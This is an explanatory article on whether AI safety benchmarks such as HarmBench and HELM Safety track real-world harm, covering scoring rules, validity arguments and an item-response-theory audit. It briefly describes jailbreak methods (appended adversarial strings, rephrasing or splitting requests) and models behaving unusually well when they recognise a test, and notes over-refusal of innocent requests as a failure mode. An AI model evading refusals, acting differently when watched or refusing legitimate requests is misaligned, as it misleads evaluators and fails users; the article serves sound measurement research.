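# How safety benchmarks are shown to track real-world risk, and when that link should be re-examined

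## What a safety benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. People read the score as evidence of how safe or dangerous an AI system is. HarmBench, for example, consists of several hundred harmful requests, and its score depends on how often a language model complies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass or failure rates. Developers publish benchmark scores in the documents released with new models, and outside groups use them to rank companies.

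Someone who learns that a model scored 94% on harmful requests usually wants to know whether people will be harmed if a company releases it. Answering that question from the score requires background assumptions that the score cannot test.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One question or task in the test | A request for a program that secretly records keystrokes |
| Scoring rule | The procedure that turns replies into a number | Two language models grade each reply, and the grades average into a score |
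| Hazard | The source of possible harm that a benchmark names | Help with a cyberattack |
| Harm | The damage itself | A thief reads someone's password and empties the account |
| Risk | How likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be | A rare attack that shuts a hospital may carry more risk than a frequent prank |
| Construct | The attribute that a score ought to measure | A tendency to refuse harmful requests |
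| Construct validity | The degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct | Support is weak if a model scores well on "refusal" only because it misunderstands the prompts |

Hazard, harm and risk are easily confused. A reply that contains working spyware is a hazard. For harm to follow, someone must want the program, install it and find a victim. A risk estimate must also cover how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, and a pass-or-fail grade includes neither. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

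### HarmBench and HELM Safety

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and the rest built around images. They had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests by hand that they judged would violate a law or a widely held norm. The text items are of three types:

- 200 direct requests, which need no background, such as the one for a keystroke recorder.
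- 100 requests set in a longer context. In one, the model reads a profile of a first-time voter and must write her a personal email claiming that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes.
- 100 requests for copyrighted text.

HarmBench includes contextual items partly because a model adds little danger by giving help that anyone could find on Google in a few minutes. HarmBench reports that one author searched for such help with 20 behaviours from each of three datasets. The searches found it for about half of the behaviours from two older datasets and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. This was a small check by an interested party, but it addressed whether a model's help adds to what a search provides, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

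An attempt counts against the model even when it would not work. A model that writes a keystroke recorder full of bugs, for example, has still failed to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, which is sensible for comparing safeguards. But because the score records what a model attempts, a weak model whose attempts fail scores as badly as a strong one whose attempts succeed.

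HELM Safety (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines HarmBench with four other benchmarks: BBQ (multiple-choice questions that probe for social stereotypes), SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly unsafe prompts), AnthropicRedTeam (conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies) and XSTest. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with innocent ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, so a model can lose points by refusing the innocent ones.

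HELM runs HarmBench differently from its creators. The original procedure modifies each request with attacks designed to get past a model's refusals, and a classifier trained for the purpose grades most of the replies. HELM sends each request unmodified, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a database entry on the test. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, then grade the replies on a five-point scale. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these two judges partly because other candidates often refused to grade offensive text. In their hardest trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable grade for only 73% of replies.

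The HarmBench score is the average of the item grades. The HELM Safety score is the mean of the five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, describe it as "commonly read as a measurement of model safety". The 2024 announcement lists 321 HarmBench prompts. The release that Stewart and colleagues downloaded in June 2026 has 400 prompts, covers 81 models and uses the same 2024 versions of the two judges. That release may be close to the last, because the leaderboards take no new evaluations after June 1, 2026, under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

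### Three claims that one score is used to support

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94 on HarmBench, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. People can use that score to support claims of very different strength.

The behaviour claim is that, in this test, the model gave replies to these particular prompts that the two judges graded at 0.94 on average. Apart from grading and recording errors, there are few ways this claim could be wrong.

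The tendency claim is that the model generally refuses harmful requests, including ones that are not in the test or that come in a different form. Most people who quote a safety score probably mean something like this.

The harm claim is that people will be harmed less often or less severely if this model is deployed instead of one that scored lower.

A behaviour claim can be true while the tendency claim fails. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, once with the plain requests and once with an automated attack that appends a string of odd characters to each request. Scores fell by 25.9% on average under attack. The order of the models also changed, with Claude 3 Haiku beating GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but losing to it under attack (0.625 to 0.765). All four scores are fine as records of behaviour, but we can't tell from either pair which model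 is more inclined to refuse until someone specifies how hard the user is pushing. Stewart and colleagues' audit of the item-level data raises a more basic doubt about whether one tendency lies behind the HarmBench score at all.

The Future of Life Institute goes further, claiming that strong performance on HELM Safety demonstrates that a model's safeguards effectively reduce risks to users. It files the benchmark under "Current Harms", a heading it says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes", although the test doesn't observe any users. The institute is more careful in the limitations section of the same document, where it concedes that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the true scope of harm.

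Kaiyom and colleagues wrote from the start that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, though it can help identify ways in which a model may be unsafe. This seems right. A model that explains how to make a bomb when asked in one plain sentence clearly has a problem, but refusing such a direct request is easy, so a refusal does little to show that the model is safe.

Averaging makes the harm claim harder to defend, because models can reach the same number by different routes. These three rows come from the 2026 index:

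| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek's model and GLM have overall scores that differ by only 0.01, but DeepSeek's did badly on stereotypes and fairly badly on HarmBench, while GLM was perfect on stereotypes and poor on XSTest. An employer who plans to screen job applicants and a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager should not treat these two models as equivalent. Gemini's average is printed as 0.87, but its five scores average about 0.70. The other four scores average 0.87 without BBQ, so the zero on BBQ looks more like a missing result than a measurement. An average can also hide a low score. In an earlier table from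 the Future of Life Institute (2025), Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and still averaged 0.84, because it did well on the four easier tests.

### Why not count the harm itself

For some harms, it is partly possible to compare the safety of two models by releasing both and counting the injuries that follow. This would be simpler than using a benchmark, but there are several obstacles.

Many harms occur in only a small fraction of conversations. Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of how often copyright infringement would lead to a lawsuit, starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items. They assume that about 1% of queries are relevant attempts, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, and that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year. These figures imply less than one lawsuit every two years, though the expected cost is still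 around $10,000 a year because a single case is expensive. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that every input is a guess to the nearest power of ten. Even so, comparing two models by counting lawsuits would take decades, and both models would be obsolete long before then.

Other harms develop slowly or leave no clear trace of their cause. The Future of Life Institute lists the erosion of users' independent thinking and effects on education among the harms that are difficult to quantify or attribute. Harms can also go unreported. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email will not report it, and the victim does not know that a chatbot was involved. When a family sues over a suicide, the two sides dispute the chatbot's role in it.

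Some harms are also too dangerous to produce on purpose. Researchers can't test whether a model helps with chemical weapons by having volunteers build and use one. Even the test items have to be harmless, and Mazeika and colleagues removed from HarmBench any detail that might have helped an attacker. Researchers use a benchmark because they can't test the real harm directly, which also makes it hard to check how well the benchmark represents that harm.

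### How a safety score differs from a capability score

Mathematics benchmarks are imperfect proxies too, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who asked for it. Yu and colleagues describe two ways in which safety is different.

A safety score contains a judgement about what counts as harm. GPT-5 is more knowledgeable and coherent than GPT-2, so it does better on any capability scale, but it may do worse on a safety scale because it can produce dangerous material that GPT-2 could not. HarmBench bases its definition of harm on the policies of four companies and on a judgement about what most reasonable people would not want a public model to do. Few would object to most of the items, but it is a value judgement to put reproducing a song lyric in the same average as helping with a chemical weapon, and to give each item equal weight.

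Harm also depends on who is asking and where. The knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful to a poisoner. When choosing test items, Mazeika and colleagues rejected requests such as how to insert custom DNA into a virus, because students and researchers with that question plausibly far outnumber attackers. This filter makes grading less ambiguous, but it removes many of the cases in which harm depends most on who is asking.

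How many people ask matters as well. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the share of real conversations that fall in a given category. The paper uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from another safety benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, and both scores look respectable. Self-harm came up in 0.05% of conversations and sexual content in 5.93%, so the formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in 110. (The paper's printed rate for sexual content is about one-seventh of this, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The formula also measures exposure rather than harm. It has no term for severity, though one bad reply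 to a suicidal teenager may outweigh any number of crude stories.

### Justifying, stabilising and re-examining the link

Anyone who wants to rely on a safety score therefore has to give reasons for believing that the score is linked to the hazard, and test those reasons. HarmBench's search-engine check is a small example of this.

A score's meaning also has to stay stable from one release to the next, or the score is of little use. For most hazards, there is no independent measure to anchor it. HELM decided to keep the same two judges, which lets a reader compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026.

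Someone has to re-examine the link between a benchmark's scores and real-world risk from time to time, because models and users change while the test items stay the same. This is hard to reconcile with keeping the benchmark fixed so that scores stay comparable. The judges that make HELM's scores comparable are now two years older than some of the replies they grade, and the five models at the top of its 2024 HarmBench results are no longer the ones people use. Replacing the judges or the items would break the comparison with every earlier score, and this causes more disruption once company rankings or legal rules depend on the scores.

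## Writing out the argument from a score to a hazard

Someone who argues that Claude Opus 4.7 is safe to release because it scored 0.94 on HarmBench leaves out most of the reasoning. People can't challenge an unstated assumption or collect evidence for it, so it helps to write the reasoning out in small steps and state the assumption behind each one.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin provided terms for this in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone argues that Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Harry's birthplace is the evidence and his nationality is the claim. The step between them depends on what Toulmin called a warrant, here the general rule that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. A warrant needs its own support, in this case the nationality laws, and it may not apply in a particular case, for example if both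 of Harry's parents were foreigners.

Researchers in educational testing apply a similar pattern to exam scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, sets out a method for validating a particular interpretation or use of a score, as opposed to the test itself. On this view "HarmBench is valid" is an incomplete sentence, because it leaves out what the reader wants to conclude from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the method to machine learning and give its general form:

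$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

M is the measurement, A is the set of assumptions and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. This usually takes several rounds.

### The chain for a HarmBench score

Suppose a company wants to put Claude Opus 4.7 into a public chatbot and gives the 0.94 as its reason. Kane's method breaks the reasoning into four links.

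| Link | Warrant | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from replies to 0.94 | The two judges grade replies as competent people would | Close agreement with human experts, for every model in the comparison | The judges often mistake a confused reply for a refusal, or miss harm that an expert sees |
| Generalisation: from these items to others like them | The items behave like a fair sample, and the model has not trained on them | New, private items written in the same way give about the same score | The score drops sharply on the new items |
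| Extrapolation: from test items to harm in real use | Models that refuse more of these requests lead to less harm among real users | Across released models, higher scores go with less harm | Attackers get the same help by rephrasing or splitting their requests |
| Decision: from expected harm to release | Releasing models above this score does more good than the alternatives | A comparison of the costs of release, delay and excessive refusal | Developers reach the threshold by making models refuse innocent requests |

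Scoring by itself supports only the behaviour claim, that the model gave acceptable replies to these prompts. Generalisation extends this to other requests of the same kind, which is part of the tendency claim. Extrapolation has to support the rest of the tendency claim, such as how the model responds to requests in a different form, and all of the harm claim.

HELM's judges are language models, so the scoring warrant depends on how well such judges agree with subject experts. Yu and colleagues checked this for their own small benchmark on teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. Their judge gave exactly the same grade as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose where the expert read meaning beyond the explicit wording. Thirty items is a small sample, and spyware is probably easier to recognise than poor counselling. Still, some of HarmBench's contextual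 items also depend on what a reply implies.

Using the same judges for every model doesn't ensure a valid comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing attack success rates, points out that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If one model opens each reply with a long warning and then complies, a judge that gives credit for warnings will overrate that model's safety every time.

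For generalisation, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are jointly sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. HarmBench does best on size. If its 400 text items were a random sample, the error in a score of 0.94 would be small:

$$\text{standard error} \leq \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{400}} \approx 0.012$$

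That gives a 95% margin of about 0.023 in either direction. A gap of 0.02 between two models could therefore easily be chance, though comparing them item by item might show that it isn't.

The other two conditions have weaker support. Mazeika and colleagues wrote and filtered the 400 requests by hand, so they are not a random sample of any larger set of requests. HarmBench has also been public since 2024, so a developer can train on it deliberately or by accident.

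One way to test the generalisation link is to rebuild the benchmark. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers had competed on for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the photographs. The gap was smaller for newer models, which should not have happened if years of tuning to the test had caused it. To do the same for HarmBench, a second team would have to write new requests from the same company policies and keep them private.

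Extrapolation is probably the weakest step in the argument. HELM sends each request once and unmodified, whereas an attacker can rephrase it, argue, or ask for a program one function at a time. A prompt's topic is also a poor guide to its risk. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts all labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into quite different groups, such as planning an operation and playing a role in a story. Some innocent prompts in that work also drew harmful replies. A model could refuse nearly every HarmBench prompt in a category and still fail on the requests real attackers send.

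Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this link into two steps. The step from one test to other tests is "extrapolation", which researchers can check with more data. The step from tests to the underlying task is "conceptualisation", which needs a theoretical argument. For example, the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. A model that offered "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer was marked correct, and adding photographs would not fix that problem. For HarmBench, the conceptual question is how much of safety consists of refusing harmful requests. Refusal may be most of safety when the request is for spyware. But it doesn't help when a chatbot wrongly reassures a user who has chest pain, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

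The decision link involves value judgments. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions from Kane: the decision rule should reflect the costs and benefits of acting on it, be fair across the relevant groups, and have no worse effects on the wider system than other rules would. A company that trusts a model's score of 0.94 might accept the model for a public chatbot but reject it for a team of security researchers who need help writing attack code.

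System effects are easy to overlook. Just as school tests influence what teachers teach, a release threshold gives developers a reason to train on material that resembles the test. As a legal example, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point in *Measurement to Meaning* to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. They warn that this classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks fail to capture the risk.

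### How doubts add up

A chain can be much weaker than any of its links. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of the four warrants and treats them as independent:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

To be 90% confident in the whole chain, they would need about 97.4% confidence in each link.

Treating the links as independent is a simplification, because one fault can damage two of them. For example, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave unusually well on both the original items and fresh ones. Confidence in the chain would be 0.9 if the links always failed together and 0.6 if no two ever did. So 0.66 is towards the pessimistic end of the possible range, but even the optimistic end is no higher than the confidence in a single link. The figure measures confidence in the argument, not the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be safe even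 if this argument fails.

The arithmetic is more useful for deciding where to work. For example, made-up confidences of 0.99 for scoring, 0.95 for generalisation, 0.5 for extrapolation and 0.9 for the decision multiply to 0.42. Perfect judges would raise the scoring confidence to 1, but the product would rise by less than 0.01. Raising extrapolation to 0.7 would bring the product to 0.59. Kane compares the links to the spans of a bridge, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers should concentrate on the weakest points. Benchmark teams often do the opposite, because improving a judge is much easier than finding out what happens to users.

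Some recent work builds this reasoning into formal rules. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how validity problems compound across three layers of an automated evaluation pipeline. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on several kinds of validity and classes a claim as speculative if the evidence for it is insufficient on any one of them. This rule is stricter than multiplication. It is also crude, but it prevents people from making up for a weak link by adding evidence for the easy ones.

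### Four accounts of validity

Kane's method is one of four influential accounts of what makes an interpretation of a score valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the four for tests of language models. Anyone defending HarmBench would have to show quite different things under each account.

The oldest approach came out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers support a test by checking that its scores fit those expectations. For a tendency to refuse harmful requests, they might expect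 HarmBench scores to rise after safety training, correlate with scores on other refusal tests, and correlate only weakly with general knowledge. Yu and colleagues doubt that last prediction for safety benchmarks in general, because the scores may mostly reflect how capable a model is.

Writing out the network of claims that links a score to a hazard makes it possible to find specific errors in it. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below GLM 5.1 on HarmBench but above it on SimpleSafetyTests. Two models provide very little evidence, but if both tests measure the same tendency to refuse, the reversed order needs an explanation.

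Denny Borsboom, a psychologist, objects that such a network can define few of the terms in psychology. Freiesleben replies that the difficulty may be practical. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs, whereas researchers can easily run the same model on many benchmarks.

Borsboom and colleagues (2004) set a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For HarmBench, the model would need to have a tendency to refuse, and that tendency would have to cause the high score. An advantage of this standard is that it rules out a model that scores well because it misunderstands the prompts. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for language models, because interpretability researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such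 as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

Refusal may be a more promising target than reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, covers attempts to find an internal "direction" associated with refusal. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate such indicators before using them as safety metrics.

Samuel Messick (1989) widened the idea of validity to cover the consequences of using a test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists his six aspects:

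- Content: how well the items cover the construct.
- Substantive: whether a sound theory supports the construct.
- Structural: whether the score reflects relationships within the construct's domain.
- Generalisability: whether the score holds for other populations, settings and tasks.
- External: whether the score predicts outcomes outside the test.
- Consequential: what risks the use of the score creates, for example for fairness.

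Under Messick's account of validity, anyone defending HarmBench would have to consider the effects of companies competing on it, including whether their models start refusing legitimate questions. Critics find this account too broad. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified.

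Kane's version partly meets this objection. It also covers how the score is used, but it makes the decision a separate link in the argument, so a reader can accept that the score predicts less harm and still reject the release threshold. However, it offers little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

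Freiesleben recommends the network account for capability tests, where people disagree about what "reasoning" means, but he and Zezulka use Kane's method to ask what a benchmark score can support. These choices are consistent because the two accounts apply to different questions. People use safety scores to make decisions, so Kane's chain is the better overall structure, with a network to support any link that depends on a "tendency to refuse". Borsboom's condition is worth keeping as a goal because evidence of the mechanism behind a refusal would give a reason to expect the same behaviour on untested requests.

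### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues reverse the usual order and start with the claim. They first ask whether it is about something observable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the claim is about the property the test measured, and whether it depends on an intermediate construct.

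The framework's example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert, so the claim of expert-level reasoning needs far more support. The framework sorts that support into five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same framework, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces it to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

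*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses three of the five validity headings, adds a question about whether a study tests for evaluation awareness, and drops criterion and consequential validity. Readers need criterion validity, which covers agreement with an outside standard or outcome, to judge whether a safety score tracks harm.

Some of the trouble starts before anyone writes a test item. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a loose background concept, an explicit version of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. It observes that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. HarmBench's developers instead settled on a standard for "harmful" before they wrote the requests, so a critic can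 dispute the standard separately from the requests.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example of narrowing an inference. They ask whether better ImageNet scores mean that computers have become better at classifying images generally. Accuracy drops a great deal when the photographs change even slightly, but the ranking of the models carries over to several other collections of images. So they drop the claim about error rates and keep the claim about rankings, which is enough for tracking progress.

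We can't assume that safety scores at least rank models reliably, because the order of models on HarmBench changed under Kaiyom and colleagues' automated attack. Rankings can also be unstable when models score close together. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 competition to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out, with 160 submitted models. When the organisers resampled the test data, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time. Anyone who wants to rank models by safety therefore has to show that the order holds when the test data are resampled and when users ask in different ways.

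### What benchmark authors leave out

Two large surveys give an idea of how often authors defend these links. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded 445. The survey covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of the papers concern alignment.

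Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and preprints for safety benchmarks. They coded papers in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. These are the results that bear most directly on the chain:

| Link | What the surveys counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% | Yu and colleagues |
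| Generalisation | Chooses at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% | Bean and colleagues |
| Generalisation | Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | Bean and colleagues |
| Extrapolation | Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Bean and colleagues |
| Extrapolation | Tests only isolated, single-turn exchanges | 68% | Yu and colleagues |
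| Extrapolation | States explicitly which risks it covers | 34% | Yu and colleagues |

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of papers define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About half (53.4%) offer some evidence of construct validity. This is a loose count, because it includes papers that only suggest their design captures what users want.

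Safety benchmarks also concentrate on familiar dangers. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of risks researchers already expect. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, and two are designed to find risks nobody anticipated. 94% of the benchmarks include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

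The percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers in Bean and colleagues' survey, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may include some of the most influential safety tests. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. Stopping when no new patterns appear works well for finding the kinds of flaw that exist, but less well for estimating how common each one is.

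Both surveys count what authors did and reported, so neither can show how often the links fail. A benchmark might track harm quite well even if its authors never mention validity. But the surveys do show that readers will usually have to construct most of the argument from score to harm themselves.

### Is safety a property of a model at all?

Some critics think no amount of work could establish the extrapolation link. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary, Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, such as recognising handwritten digits. Being safe isn't a well-specified task, because nobody can list the situations it covers and then sample from them.

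Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a related argument to safety in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is phishing. A request for a persuasive email to customers could come from a marketer or a thief, and the model has no way to distinguish them because the malicious part is often a link or attachment outside the text. The model could write the same words for either sender, so its reply doesn't determine whether anyone gets hurt.

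A model-level score depends on the model, the items and the grading. Harm also depends on who the users are, what product surrounds the model, and whether a spam filter or a suspicious bank clerk prevents it. Two deployments of the same model can therefore have identical scores and cause very different amounts of harm. Different models that perform equally well can also differ in harm. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fall short equally often in one kind of suicide-related conversation, but that GPT-5.6 Sol carries about 14 times the potential harm, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Better test items wouldn't remove the problem, because they can't measure who uses a model or what safeguards surround it.

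The critics are right that a model-level score can't establish real-world safety alone, but it may still help once someone adds the missing information. Road deaths depend on drivers, weather and speed limits as well as cars' braking distances, and a safety engineer who knows the other factors still wants to know a car's braking distance.

Salaudeen and colleagues make a general version of this reply, arguing that a test that fails to measure a broad construct can still support a narrower claim. How much the test can support depends on the hazard. The phishing argument is strong where the same text serves honest and dishonest users equally well. It is much weaker for a working program that secretly records keystrokes, because the reply itself contains the dangerous part and a larger share of the people asking have bad intentions. HarmBench consists mostly of requests like the keystroke program,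 so its score gives almost no information about dual-use help.

Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.94 supports only the claim that the model usually doesn't give harmful help, as judged by two language models from 2024, when a user sends a request like those in HarmBench once and without disguise. A company could reasonably use this test to reject a model that does badly. To claim that fewer people will be harmed, the company would also need evidence about persistent attackers, the people who will use its product, and the safeguards around the model.

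## Testing whether the items measure one attribute

A HarmBench score is an average of 400 item grades. Reading it as a "tendency to refuse" assumes that one attribute of the model drives all 400 replies. Researchers can test this assumption without data on real-world harm, because it constrains which models pass which items. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each item, the "response matrix". An average score keeps only the row totals and discards which items each model passed.

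If many models refuse to write spyware but fail the copyright items, the copyright items could measure something else or be harder tests of the same tendency, and the pattern of results alone is not enough to tell which.

### Item response theory

Item response theory separates these two explanations by estimating how hard each item is. It comes from educational and psychological testing, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe it as one of the most popular statistical approaches in that field. To apply it to safety benchmarks, researchers treat each AI model as a test-taker and each safe reply as a correct answer. The usual version has two parameters for each item:

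$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's position on the attribute. Testers call it "ability", though for HarmBench it would be a tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, $a_j$, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, discrimination realistically falls between 0 and 2, and a negative value is a sign that the item needs revision, because more able test-takers should not do worse on it.

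Take two models and two items with made-up values:

| | Model X ($\theta = 0$) | Model Y ($\theta = 1.5$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: easy, low discrimination ($b = -1$, $a = 1$) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Item 2: hard, high discrimination ($b = 1$, $a = 2$) | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

For example, X's chance on item 2 is $1/(1 + e^{-2(0-1)}) = 1/(1 + e^{2}) \approx 0.12$. Item 2 separates the models much better because its difficulty lies between their abilities and its curve is steeper.

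Model Y has the better chance on both items, and the formula implies that the same is true of any other item with positive discrimination. The single-attribute assumption is therefore testable. If X reliably beat Y on one group of items and lost to it on another, no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce the results. Stanford University's *Models*, a chapter from the online edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a model that beats its rival at mathematics but loses to it at coding.

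A plain average needs the even stronger assumption that every item has the same discrimination. The number of passes contains all the information about ability only in this special case, which testers call the Rasch model. Suppose X passed only item 1 and Y passed only item 2. Both would average 0.5, but the two-parameter formula would rate Y higher because item 2 has twice the discrimination and therefore twice the weight.

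### Comparing one dimension with several

To allow for more than one attribute, researchers give each model several abilities and each item a discrimination on each of them. With $d$ attributes, or dimensions, the formula becomes:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})}}$$

Extra dimensions make it easier to fit the data, including its noise, so a closer fit is weak evidence for them. A fairer comparison is to hide some of the responses, fit each model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. Stewart and colleagues did this with five different random splits, hiding a fifth of the responses each time.

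They scored the predictions mainly by log-loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the fitted formula gave to what happened. Lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Models passed 67% of the HarmBench items under Stewart and colleagues' grading, so predicting a 67% chance of passing every time would give about 0.63.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues' October 2026 audit began with the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated. Mean pass rates on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, which leaves too little variation between models to analyse. Any information in HELM Safety about which current models refuse more therefore comes almost entirely from the fourth dataset, HarmBench.

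The HarmBench analysis covers 81 models and 398 of the 400 items. A reply passed only if both judges gave it the top grade.

| How the formula explains the responses | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, equal discriminations (Rasch) | 0.330 |
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One dimension, three parameters per item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, with no grouping of items | 0.282 to 0.287 |
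| Three dimensions: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions: one for each harm topic | 0.255 |

The third parameter sets a minimum chance of passing, which in exams allows for lucky guesses. Including it gave the best single-dimension result, 0.322, but the three-dimension version did better in all five splits, raising the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 0.72 to 0.77.

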